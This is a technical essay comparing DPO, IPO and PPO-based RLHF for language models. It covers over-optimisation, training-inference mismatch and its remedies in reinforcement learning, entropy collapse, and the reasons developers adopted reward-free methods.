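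The remaining difference between DPO and RLHF appears when the example's reference probabilities are changed to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. With β at 0.1, a policy with probabilities of 0.970, 0.010 and 0.020 has almost the same DPO loss, about 0.49, as one with probabilities of 0.100, 0.001 and 0.899. Both make the first response about 100 times as likely as the second, and the loss has no term for the unseen third response. RLHF would reach the second policy only if the reward model scored the unseen response about 0.54 points above the preferred one. That error is modest, but a developer could inspect the score or raise β.

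The theorem also describes which policies minimise the loss, but not which of them training will reach. Training starts at the reference model, takes a limited number of small steps and changes the probabilities of all responses together through shared weights. In the original example, a response with a probability of exactly zero would normally stay at zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether probability shifts to unseen responses in practice.

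Xu and colleagues ran a small experiment with eight prompts, eight responses to each and small networks. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO samples from the policy, so its KL penalty applied to those responses directly and kept them rare. Rafailov and colleagues trained on one preference pair in a decision tree small enough to track every path. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs with the same β also varied widely, as expected if many policies fit the pair equally well.

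These are toy settings with very little data, which exaggerates the effect. The meaningless code that DPO produced on CodeContests is consistent with the same cause but does not prove it. The remedies with the best evidence bring the data and the policy closer together. Extra supervised fine-tuning on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised DPO's safety rate on that dataset and improved its helpfulness score from −4.19 to −1.62. Iterative DPO covers more of the policy's own responses during training.

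### Labels that look certain

Most datasets label each pair once. If 73% of people would prefer response A to response B, a single label for A looks the same as it would if everyone preferred A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, complete agreement corresponds to an infinite gap in reward, so DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum.

A larger β slows this process but does not stop it. The loss falls to 0.01 when the log-ratios differ by 46 if β is 0.1, or by 4.6 if β is 1, and a wider gap would reduce it further in both cases. RLHF has an additional safeguard because the reward model's scores are finite once developers stop training it, and the KL penalty limits the policy's response to them. If the gap in scores is 3 and β is 1, the best policy multiplies the odds by 20, however long the reinforcement learning continues.

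Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to restore the limit. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues used, its loss is

(β × difference between the log-ratios − 1)²

The target difference is 10 when β is 0.1 and 1 when β is 1. If the difference overshoots to 15 in the first case, the loss rises to 0.25 and training brings the difference back toward 10. The penalty weight β again determines how far a pair can move the policy, even when the pair's label never varies.

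Azar and colleagues claimed an advantage for IPO over DPO only "on some illustrative examples". Later experiments by Rafailov and colleagues are better evidence. IPO's policies stayed closer to the reference model than DPO's at the same β and were less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. The SLiC loss also has a target, but it stops pushing a pair once the pair reaches it, and its policies over-optimised about as much as DPO's. IPO may do better because it also pulls back pairs that overshoot the target.

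IPO does not address displacement, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss as +5 and 0. Razin and colleagues obtained similar results when they repeated their one-word experiments with IPO.

### Which kinds of instability remain

DPO helps most with the erratic updates that can make a PPO run diverge, because it has no critic and trains on fixed data. But the policy can still collapse when updates are steady, and the loss curve may not show it. In the refusal experiment, the loss fell as intended while the models became less safe. On CodeContests, the policy stopped writing working programs altogether.

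Without a reward model, developers have fewer settings to choose, but those that remain still matter a great deal. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, β and the length of training determined whether policies ended near their peak or well past it. Razin and colleagues found that whether their policies refused more or less often depended on the choice of preference pairs.

Over-optimisation still occurs with DPO, and it is harder to notice than with PPO. PPO generates text throughout training, so developers can track response length and KL divergence in the logs. Standard DPO generates no text during training, so to catch the same problems developers have to stop at intervals, sample responses and have someone judge them, which brings back part of the work that DPO was meant to save.

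## Is reinforcement learning for language models still unstable?

Reinforcement learning generates text throughout training, which helps developers spot problems but also introduces a new source of instability. One program usually generates the responses while another updates the policy, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Many researchers now consider this training-inference mismatch a main cause of collapse. Errors in a learned reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because recent runs have collapsed even when the reward was a simple check of the final answer.

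### Two programs, one policy

Developers sample responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with a separate trainer. Both programs load the same weights, but they round intermediate results, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The two programs add in different orders, and an engine may change its order when the number of requests changes.

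The differences are usually tiny but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break. In one of the paper's training runs, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach 1.0 in log-probability, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

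Stale weights are the other source of mismatch. To save time, many systems let the sampler keep writing while the trainer works, so the responses come from an earlier version of the policy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources by running the trainer once more with the sampler's old weights:

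log(p_new / q) = log(p_new / p_old) + log(p_old / q)

Here q is the sampler's probability for a token, p_old is the trainer's probability with the weights the sampler used, and p_new is the trainer's probability with its current weights. The first term on the right is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. If q is 0.300, p_old is 0.294 and p_new is 0.350, the lag is 0.174 and the numerical discrepancy is −0.020.

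Small errors matter more in long responses because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A consistent log-probability error of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which changes the ratio for the whole sequence by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Independent errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving a factor of about 1.4. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the error in the update is at most a constant times the square of the response length. Tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may be far below it.

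A mismatch can also push the policy in a consistent direction. Suppose the trainer gives two equally good tokens a probability of 50% each, while the sampler gives them 60% and 40%. If both have an advantage of +1, on-policy updates would cancel. With this sampler, the first token appears more often, so training raises its probability. If both advantages are −1, training lowers the first token's probability and moves the trainer further from the sampler.

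Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. In the example, weights of 0.5/0.6 and 0.5/0.4 restore the balance. Score centering subtracts the average update that the sampler's probabilities would produce if all tokens were equally good.

### Can rounding errors alone ruin a run?

Zhong and colleagues tested this by building VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and training the same models with VeXact and with vLLM. The largest was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters that uses only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. They trained it on mathematics problems using REINFORCE, with one update per batch, so neither stale weights nor reuse of old samples could explain a difference between the runs.

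With vLLM, training improved at first but began to fail after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. This is strong evidence that numerical differences alone can destabilise training, at least in this set-up.

Smaller models trained with GRPO also failed under both ways of obtaining the old probabilities in the PPO ratio. When the trainer recalculated them, reward on a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed almost to zero after step 1,665. Taking them directly from vLLM avoided the final collapse, but reward still fell to about 0.4. VeXact kept reward at around 0.93. The three setups ranked in the same order in runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model.

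The usual warning signs were unreliable. In the run that recalculated the old probabilities, estimates of the KL divergence stayed close to those of the stable run for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. Zhong and colleagues could detect the problem by examining positive and negative advantages separately, because the mismatch distorted each group's contribution to the update differently.

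### When the sampler falls behind

Li and colleagues compared the effects of numerical differences and stale weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps, three times with each method, on 512 responses per step. One sampler used 8-bit numbers to save memory and time, a practice called quantisation. Another kept the initial weights for all 40 steps. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after on-policy training.

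| Training method | Quantised sampler (%) | Stale sampler (%) | Quantised and stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no correction | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Importance weighting | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Importance weighting with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| Discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) | not tested | 31.7 | 30.3 |

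Score centering removed all the harm from quantisation, but with stale weights the best method recovered only about 62% of the on-policy gain. The quantised sampler's numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training, whereas the policy lag grew a hundredfold because each biased update moved the trainer further from the sampler and made the next update more biased. PPO's clipping did not stop this, since it limited movement only from the start of each batch, and most of the lag had built up over earlier batches.

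These experiments also qualify the argument about long sequences. On long responses, the quantised sampler's errors added up to 8.9 in log terms, a sequence ratio of about 7,000, yet score centering kept the bias in the update no larger than ordinary noise. A large sequence ratio is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem when a method uses it as a weight or when the errors are related to what the policy is learning.

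Importance weighting also has a limit, because as the policies separate, a few tokens receive very large weights and a large batch becomes no more informative than a small one. If 10% of the tokens have a weight of 5.5 and the rest have 0.5, the batch is about as informative as an equally weighted batch 31% of its size. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this effective batch size fell below half the actual size at step 11. Training with importance weighting then began to fail, and the model finished at 0.5% accuracy, down from 33.4% before training.

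DLC centres the numerical discrepancy, clips the policy lag and copies the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective batch size falls below half. With one such copy in each run, the larger model reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training. Without the copy, two of three runs collapsed into answers of about 26 tokens. The failure began in text that the stale sampler rarely generated, so corrections to the sampled tokens could not fix it.

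The main experiments trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 40 steps on one puzzle task. A sampler that receives no new weights for 40 steps is an extreme case. Another experiment, closer to common practice, kept the sampler at most four versions behind. In single runs of this setup on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the uncorrected method still ended at zero accuracy, while importance weighting reached 52.9%, DLC 55.9% and on-policy training 56.8%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, importance weighting with centering reached 51.8% with a sampler that received no new weights, compared with 55.3% for on-policy training.

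DLC was also slow, at 113 seconds per step compared with 50 for on-policy training, though Li and colleagues attribute some of this to unnecessary work in their implementation. Copying the weights to the sampler took only 1.2 seconds per step in their set-up, so letting them go stale saved almost no time. Stale weights are worth using only in systems where they greatly reduce the time the sampler and trainer spend waiting for each other.

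In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made about 1,000 updates from each batch of responses, where four is typical. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training was stable but the model stopped improving early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned much faster, but training then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to low-scoring responses containing a token whose probability under the policy had fallen at least 10,000-fold since it was sampled. Ignoring the text after these tokens helped, but ignoring only the tokens themselves did not. GRPO checks each token's probability ratio separately, so it kept making large updates on text that followed an opening the policy would almost never write. Their final method ignores the whole response if it contains such a token. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and finished training 1.53 times as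 fast on average.

This is consistent with the collapses Li and colleagues saw, because Tian and colleagues changed the clipping, removed the harmful responses and refreshed the sampler between stages. Both studies found that correcting tokens one at a time is not enough when the policy no longer generates the text before them.

### Which remedies work?

Most systems that use importance weights cap them, because a few extreme weights can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Exact weights would have removed the bias from each token but made the theoretical limit on the update's error more than 20 times higher than with no correction. A fixed cap avoids this but mostly affects tokens the model is uncertain about. For example, a shift of 0.5 in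 log-odds produces a weight of 1.006 for a token with 99% probability and 1.52 for one with 20%.

To fix this, they cap the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is a setting. With λ at 1, the cap is 1.01 for the first token and 1.8 for the second, so the method treats a shift of a given size the same way at every level of confidence. It had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested.

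Other results for importance weighting conflict. On their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Zhong and colleagues came close to VeXact's performance by capping the weights of individual tokens and rejecting whole responses with a large total mismatch. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhang and colleagues found that capping the weights of individual tokens prevented collapse, but most versions only delayed it, and training then collapsed more completely than without them. Results therefore depend on the version and threshold, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these is largely guesswork without an exact engine to compare against.

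A developer can also reduce the discrepancy at its source by using FP16 instead of BF16. Both are 16-bit floating-point formats, but FP16 uses more bits for precision and fewer for range, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller for numbers that both can represent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues note in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) that Qi and others reported FP16 could resolve the mismatch. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it, their run collapsed much as it had with BF16, so FP16 may be enough in some systems but not in all.

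Mixture-of-experts models need a more specific fix. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and this may greatly change the layer's output. Ma and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

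Their method, Rollout Routing Replay, records the sampler's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones. It halved the KL divergence between the two programs, bringing it close to that of a model without experts. When training began from a fine-tuned model and used one update per batch, GRPO collapsed at step 60. Capped importance weights delayed the collapse to step 105, and the run with router replay was still stable when it ended at step 180. The best average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were 62.2 for GRPO alone, 66.2 with capped weights and 71.8 with router replay. Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so all three scores are probably somewhat too high.

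Router replay added only about 3% to training time, and it also prevented a collapse in training on software-engineering tasks. Adding importance weights to it lowered the average score to 70.1, so combining remedies does not always help. GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for the whole response, was another stable choice. With eight updates per batch, it also reached step 180 and finished 1.3 points behind GRPO with router replay.

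Zhang and colleagues argue that the learning rate is a more general solution. Halving it roughly halves the useful progress from a small update but reduces the harm from noise to a quarter. On Qwen3-4B-Base, average response length tripled around step 110, and training collapsed around step 300. They started with the usual rate and halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of that value. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 only delayed it. The schedule also stabilised their FP16 run and improved accuracy when they added it to capped importance weights.

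The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step at which length begins to surge. This number comes from tests on two models, so it may not suit others. The broader claim, that smaller updates can keep the mismatch under control, has more support because reducing the learning rate helped in several set-ups.

They also conclude that numerical mismatch grows during training, whereas Li and colleagues found it nearly constant. Part of the growth may come from measuring mismatch as a sum over the whole response, which tends to rise with length. But Ma and colleagues also saw growth per token. In their run that collapsed at step 60, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. The numerical gap may therefore stay constant in a short run with brief responses, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, and grow later in longer runs.

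### Entropy collapse

A policy can also stop exploring too early, even if the sampler and trainer agree exactly. This is called entropy collapse, because the policy's entropy falls as it concentrates its probability on a few ways of responding.

Reinforcement learning can directly reward only the responses that the policy samples. A good but unusual solution with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight responses. When it doesn't appear, training favours more common solutions, and its probability tends to fall. If it falls to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will contain it. Eventually all eight responses may be so similar that they earn the same reward, and training on that prompt stops.

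PPO's clipping can make this worse. It usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to 1.2 per batch, so a token that starts at 1% can reach only about 6% after ten batches, however useful it is. DAPO therefore raises only the upper limit, to 1.28, so the same token could reach about 12%. The change has no effect when the program makes just one update per batch, because the ratio is then still 1.

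Adding an entropy bonus to the reward is a more direct remedy, but the Fudan team found it sensitive to its settings. The KL penalty also helps to preserve variety if the reference model's responses are varied. Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate schedule kept entropy higher than a constant rate did. Ma and colleagues saw entropy rise steadily after about step 25 with router replay, but it rose much later and fluctuated without it. Entropy therefore does not have to fall, and erratic entropy may be a symptom of mismatch.

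### Curable faults or a lasting cost?

The results with VeXact are the best evidence that instability is a series of fixable faults. Changing the inference engine prevented a collapse without changing the reward, the data or the algorithm. Router replay had much the same effect on a 30-billion-parameter model over 180 steps, each with 2,048 responses of up to about 30,000 tokens. The Ling team, which Yu and colleagues cite for a rule that ignores tokens with extreme importance ratios, has applied reinforcement learning to a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters.

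These results show that large runs can be stable, but they do not show that stability is predictable. The experiments with VeXact and router replay ran for a fixed number of steps, and some of the failures described above appeared only after hundreds of steps in which training seemed to go well. The experiments also do not establish whether a small trial run can reveal which settings will keep a much larger one stable.

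Keeping training stable may continue to take extra work and computing time, because developers use separate samplers, stale weights and low-precision numbers to save time, and each of these can bring the mismatch back. VeXact runs somewhat slower because it keeps its calculations in a fixed order. Changes in model design can also create new faults, as routing did in mixture-of-experts models. A developer who fixes every known fault in one system may still have to repeat some of the work for the next.

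Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different sources of mismatch. Developers can remove most numerical mismatch, or correct for it, with modest overhead. They accept stale weights to gain speed at the expense of some stability, and can reverse that choice by updating the sampler more often. Either problem can still make an ordinary implementation fail without much warning, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unstable in principle.

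The evidence also comes mostly from reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, and it may not transfer fully to training on preferences. Zhang et al. and Li et al. both trained without a KL penalty, the most effective stabiliser in the Fudan experiments. Preference training usually keeps the penalty and often uses shorter responses, so it may suffer less from mismatch. But it relies on a learned reward model, and none of these remedies prevents over-optimisation of that model.

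DPO on fixed data avoids the sampler problem because it generates no responses during training, and its loss doesn't use probabilities from the model that generated the data. Numerical errors can still arise if a developer precomputes the reference model's probabilities with a different program from the one used for training. With responses of 1,000 and 500 tokens and a β of 0.1, a consistent log-probability error of 0.01 per token would shift DPO's margin by 0.5. But this error stays fixed during training, and using the same program for both models removes it.

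## Did instability drive developers to reward-free methods?

DPO on fixed data avoids the faults that come from sampling, but this does not show that developers chose it for that reason. The papers that introduced reward-free methods usually list instability among several complaints, and they mention cost more consistently. Developers later returned to reinforcement learning for mathematics and code while training runs were still collapsing, which suggests that they would accept instability for a large enough gain.

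### The reasons in the original papers

The strongest early complaint about instability came in *RAFT*, where Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) wrote that the "inefficiencies and instabilities" of reinforcement learning often stand in the way of training on preferences. In their method, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the policy trains on it by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The cycle then repeats. Instability was a reason to drop PPO, but it did not require dropping the learned reward.

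The table sorts the reasons each paper gives for its method. A dash means that the reason does not appear in the paper's opening argument.

| Method | Training instability | Sensitivity to settings | Memory or compute | Engineering effort | Results claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF (April 2023) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Comparable to PPO |
| RAFT (April 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better than the starting model |
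| SLiC-HF (May 2023) | Conjectured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Competitive with PPO |
| DPO (May 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As good as PPO or better |
| KTO (February 2024) | Yes | Only for a PPO variant | Yes | – | As good as DPO or better |
| ORPO (March 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better than some larger models |
| SimPO (May 2024) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Better than DPO |

All seven papers mention memory or compute, while four state outright that reinforcement learning is unstable. Even the DPO paper gives instability less space than its reputation suggests. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF unstable in their abstract and again in their theoretical analysis. In the introduction, they instead criticize its complexity and the computation needed to train several models and sample from one of them throughout training. In the conclusion, they describe DPO's practical benefit as lowering the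 barrier to training on human preferences.

Zhao and colleagues, at Google, described PPO's practical drawbacks in the most detail. Its extra networks take up memory that could hold a larger policy, and running it requires "niche expertise". Because they considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, they compared SLiC-HF with summaries OpenAI had already released instead of training a PPO model themselves. The comparison therefore gave them no evidence about how often PPO fails.

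SLiC-HF samples roughly as many summaries as OpenAI's PPO run, about a million, so most of the time it saves comes from sampling them in parallel. PPO updates the policy after each batch of 512 and uses the updated policy to write the next batch, so it needs about 2,000 successive rounds. SLiC-HF samples every summary from the fixed SFT model, so many machines can write summaries at once. It would save this time even if every PPO run were perfectly stable.

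Yuan and colleagues complained mainly that PPO has many settings and uses four models. Their method, RRHF, adds only 30 lines to a program for supervised fine-tuning. On eight 80-gigabyte processors, sampling took four to six hours and training another four to six, but a run took about 30 hours when they sampled from the policy during training. RRHF's average reward was consistent across three runs, at −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, but they reported only one figure for the matching PPO model, −1.03, so the two methods' consistency can't be compared.

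By 2024, designers of new methods were trying to improve on DPO as well as PPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe RLHF as slow and "quite unstable in practice", especially when training is spread over many machines. But they designed KTO because companies can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down more cheaply than a comparison. In KTO, they replaced prospect theory's value function with a logistic curve because the original function's exponent made optimisation numerically unstable.

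*SimPO* aimed for better results and lower memory use than DPO. It reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, and left the comparison with PPO to future work. In its experiments, tuning was crucial for every offline method, including DPO, which contradicts the idea that reward-free methods need little tuning.

The strongest SimPO model also used a learned reward model. The starting model, Gemma-2-9B-it, wrote the responses, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked them to produce the training pairs. Training on these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%. The policy's loss was reward-free, but its training data depended on a reward model, so distrust of learned rewards cannot explain the choice of SimPO here. Scoring responses before training is simpler than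 keeping a reward model inside a reinforcement-learning loop, and the policy still benefits from what the reward model has learned.

### How the claim of instability spread

Later papers often repeated the claim without testing it. Hong and colleagues wrote that RLHF needs extensive searches for good settings because of "the instability of PPO", citing the DPO paper and one other. The DPO paper gives a theoretical argument about noisy updates but doesn't report how many runs failed.

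Two years after DPO, *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) still cited PPO's instability as background for a new version of DPO. The new method trains only on the tokens where the policy and the reference model differ most in the desired direction. The experiments compared it with supervised fine-tuning, ordinary DPO and a distillation method, but not with PPO.

The same experiments did measure how sensitive the new method was to its settings. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it won 22.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 13.4% for ordinary DPO. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 cut its win rate to 17.9%, about half its lead over DPO. Training on 20% of tokens instead of 40% lowered the win rate to 18.7%. A developer who switched to this method to avoid tuning would still have had other settings to tune.

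*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* calls training instability a critical limitation of RLHF. As examples of failures in the reinforcement-learning phase, it gives reward hacking and mode collapse, in which the policy's responses lose their variety. DPO is also prone to reward hacking. The survey also says that RLOO, GRPO and other methods without a critic reduce PPO's demands "while maintaining stable optimization". If so, its objection applies to particular versions of reinforcement learning, and developers could have addressed it without adopting DPO.

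The claim still has some basis in experiments. Chan and colleagues found that ordinary PPO lost good policies as they increased the length of the film reviews, and the Fudan team had to add several safeguards before PPO ran reliably. Papers that only repeat the claim in their introductions add no evidence, however many there are. An introduction also has to justify a new method, so the complaints it lists are an imperfect guide to why the researchers began the work, and a worse guide to why other people adopted the method.

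### Which released models used DPO

Model developers' choices are better evidence of what drove adoption. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, names Zephyr-β as the model that started the trend toward DPO in October 2023. He also lists Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron-4 340B and Tülu 3 as models trained with DPO or one of its variants. The listed models run to late 2024 and range from 7 billion to several hundred billion parameters, so developers used DPO beyond small experiments.

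Lambert's list does not give the stages of training or each developer's reasons for choosing a method. It shows that developers used DPO, but not that they had abandoned PPO, since a model on the list may have used reinforcement learning as well. The list also ends too early to show how developers of later reasoning models divided training between the two methods.

Lambert himself attributes developers' use of DPO to convenience. He thinks its greatest effect was making it easier to start experimenting with this kind of training. He accepts that controlled studies put DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but says developers still use it extensively because it is simple and lets them test changes to their data quickly. If data usually matters far more than the algorithm, as he thinks, a developer could reasonably accept a slightly weaker method to run more experiments.

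The timing gives some support to this account. Developers took up DPO only after the search for suitable data and learning rates that Lambert recalls, so the method did not work immediately with any reasonable settings. Removing the reinforcement-learning loop was evidently not enough to make a method popular, since SLiC-HF had also removed it slightly earlier and was not widely adopted. Lambert attributes this to "a combination of luck and effectiveness".

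Training took Ivison and colleagues 9 hours with DPO and three days with PPO. Trying their nine combinations of β and learning rate would take 81 hours with DPO, only a little longer than a single PPO run. The same search would take 27 days with PPO. Even if the two methods were equally sensitive to their settings, finding good ones would take far longer with PPO.

Instability adds to PPO's training time, but it would have to be severe to matter as much as the basic difference in speed. If a quarter of PPO runs collapse and the developer notices only at the end, the average time needed to get one successful run rises from 72 hours to 96. If half collapse, it rises to 144. Even a PPO that never failed would take eight times as long as DPO. These figures come from one set-up, and faster sampling would narrow the gap, but they show that a developer could prefer DPO without ever having seen a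 PPO run collapse.

### Did small teams simply lack the means?

Another explanation is that DPO suited universities and small companies, which could not run PPO well, while large laboratories kept using PPO. Some evidence supports this. Dong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one such model take up 14 gigabytes and those of four take up 56, not counting the extra memory needed for training. *RAFT* loads one model at a time, so any team with enough memory for supervised fine-tuning can use it.

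The failure of the public PPO model in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment suggests that software was also a limit. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, which used PPO according to Xu and colleagues, had the staff to find the right settings and fix the bugs that outsiders ran into.

But the division between large and small developers is not clear-cut. Llama 3 came from Meta and Nemotron-4 from Nvidia, both of which had ample processors and engineers. Zhao and colleagues worked at Google and still chose not to rebuild OpenAI's PPO system for their comparison. Memory is also a problem for large developers, because they train larger models. The weights of a model with 340 billion parameters take up 680 gigabytes at two bytes each, and four networks of that size take up 2.7 terabytes. Developers can use a smaller reward model and critic, but the extra networks still require substantial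 memory at any scale.

Memory savings alone cannot explain the pattern either. RRHF, SLiC-HF, ORPO and SimPO all train without the reference model that standard DPO keeps, yet DPO became the best-known method. Once developers no longer needed PPO's four networks, dropping the reference model too apparently mattered less than having a method that worked well and that other people already knew how to use.

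The simplest reading is that developers weighed the difficulty of using each method against the gain they expected. Collapsed runs were one difficulty, along with slow sampling, extra networks and software maintenance. For conversation, the gain from PPO was small, so even a well-equipped laboratory could decide it was not worth the trouble.

### Why reinforcement learning returned for mathematics and code

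With verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, developers no longer have to collect preferences or train a reward model, and the check on each answer stays accurate however far the policy moves during training.

The memory argument against reinforcement learning also weakened. PPO uses four networks, but developers can remove three of them. A verifiable reward replaces the reward model, GRPO and RLOO do without the critic, and developers who drop the KL penalty no longer need the reference model. With all three changes, only the policy remains, so reinforcement learning can train with no more networks than a reward-free method. The system that generates responses usually holds another copy of the policy, however.

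Sampling is still slow, but it yields more useful training data. Suppose a policy solves two of eight attempts at a problem. The check labels all eight with very little computation, and the update makes the two correct solutions more likely. As the policy improves, its new attempts provide examples at its current level. Iterative DPO can also use such examples, unlike training on a fixed set of preference pairs, but it performed much worse than PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments.

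DeepSeek-R1 made this approach widely known, but training had not become reliably stable by then. Runs with verifiable rewards still collapsed in later experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. Large developers may have had private remedies, and outside experiments may exaggerate the failures those developers faced. Still, if instability had been the main obstacle, reinforcement learning should have returned only after someone had largely fixed it.

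The return to reinforcement learning also shows that developers weighed the effort of building such a system against the improvement it offered. Many decided against building one for a small improvement in conversation, but they built one and worked on its faults once it could greatly improve mathematics and programming.

This does not settle the choice for open-ended answers, which have no answer key. If someone asks how to raise a difficult subject with a manager, a program can check whether the response stays under 200 words or follows a requested format, but a response can pass both checks and still give bad advice. Judging the advice requires people or a learned model that imitates their judgement. A developer who uses such a reward model must again deal with its errors, and usually needs the KL penalty and reference model too.

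Lambert nevertheless expects reasoning models to bring investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences. A developer who has built fast samplers and reliable training software for mathematics can use them for conversation at little extra cost. He predicts that this work will make the software more robust and preserve reinforcement learning's lead over DPO. The prediction assumes that much of the earlier difficulty lay in the software. Better software would help prevent collapse and speed up training, but it would not make a learned reward more accurate.

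### What undisclosed training hides

Outsiders often cannot tell which method developers used to train a released model. *SimPO*, for example, starts some experiments from the public chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It calls these "SFT models" for simplicity, but notes that the models' developers had not disclosed the training procedure and that the models might already have gone through full RLHF.

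The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% after further training with DPO and 44.7% with SimPO. If the chat version had already gone through DPO, as Lambert's list suggests, the 26.0% includes the effect of that first round. The experiment then measures what a second round of preference training adds, and is weak evidence about the value of preference training as a whole.

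Failed runs are even harder to see. One developer might abandon PPO after five collapses, while another never tries it because DPO is cheaper, and both could publish the same description of a model trained with DPO. A third might lose five PPO runs, succeed on the sixth and report only the final settings, which would make PPO look more stable than it was. Published recipes therefore cannot rule out that instability was the deciding factor at particular companies. Settling the question would require records of each developer's abandoned runs, including why they were stopped and how much computing time was lost.
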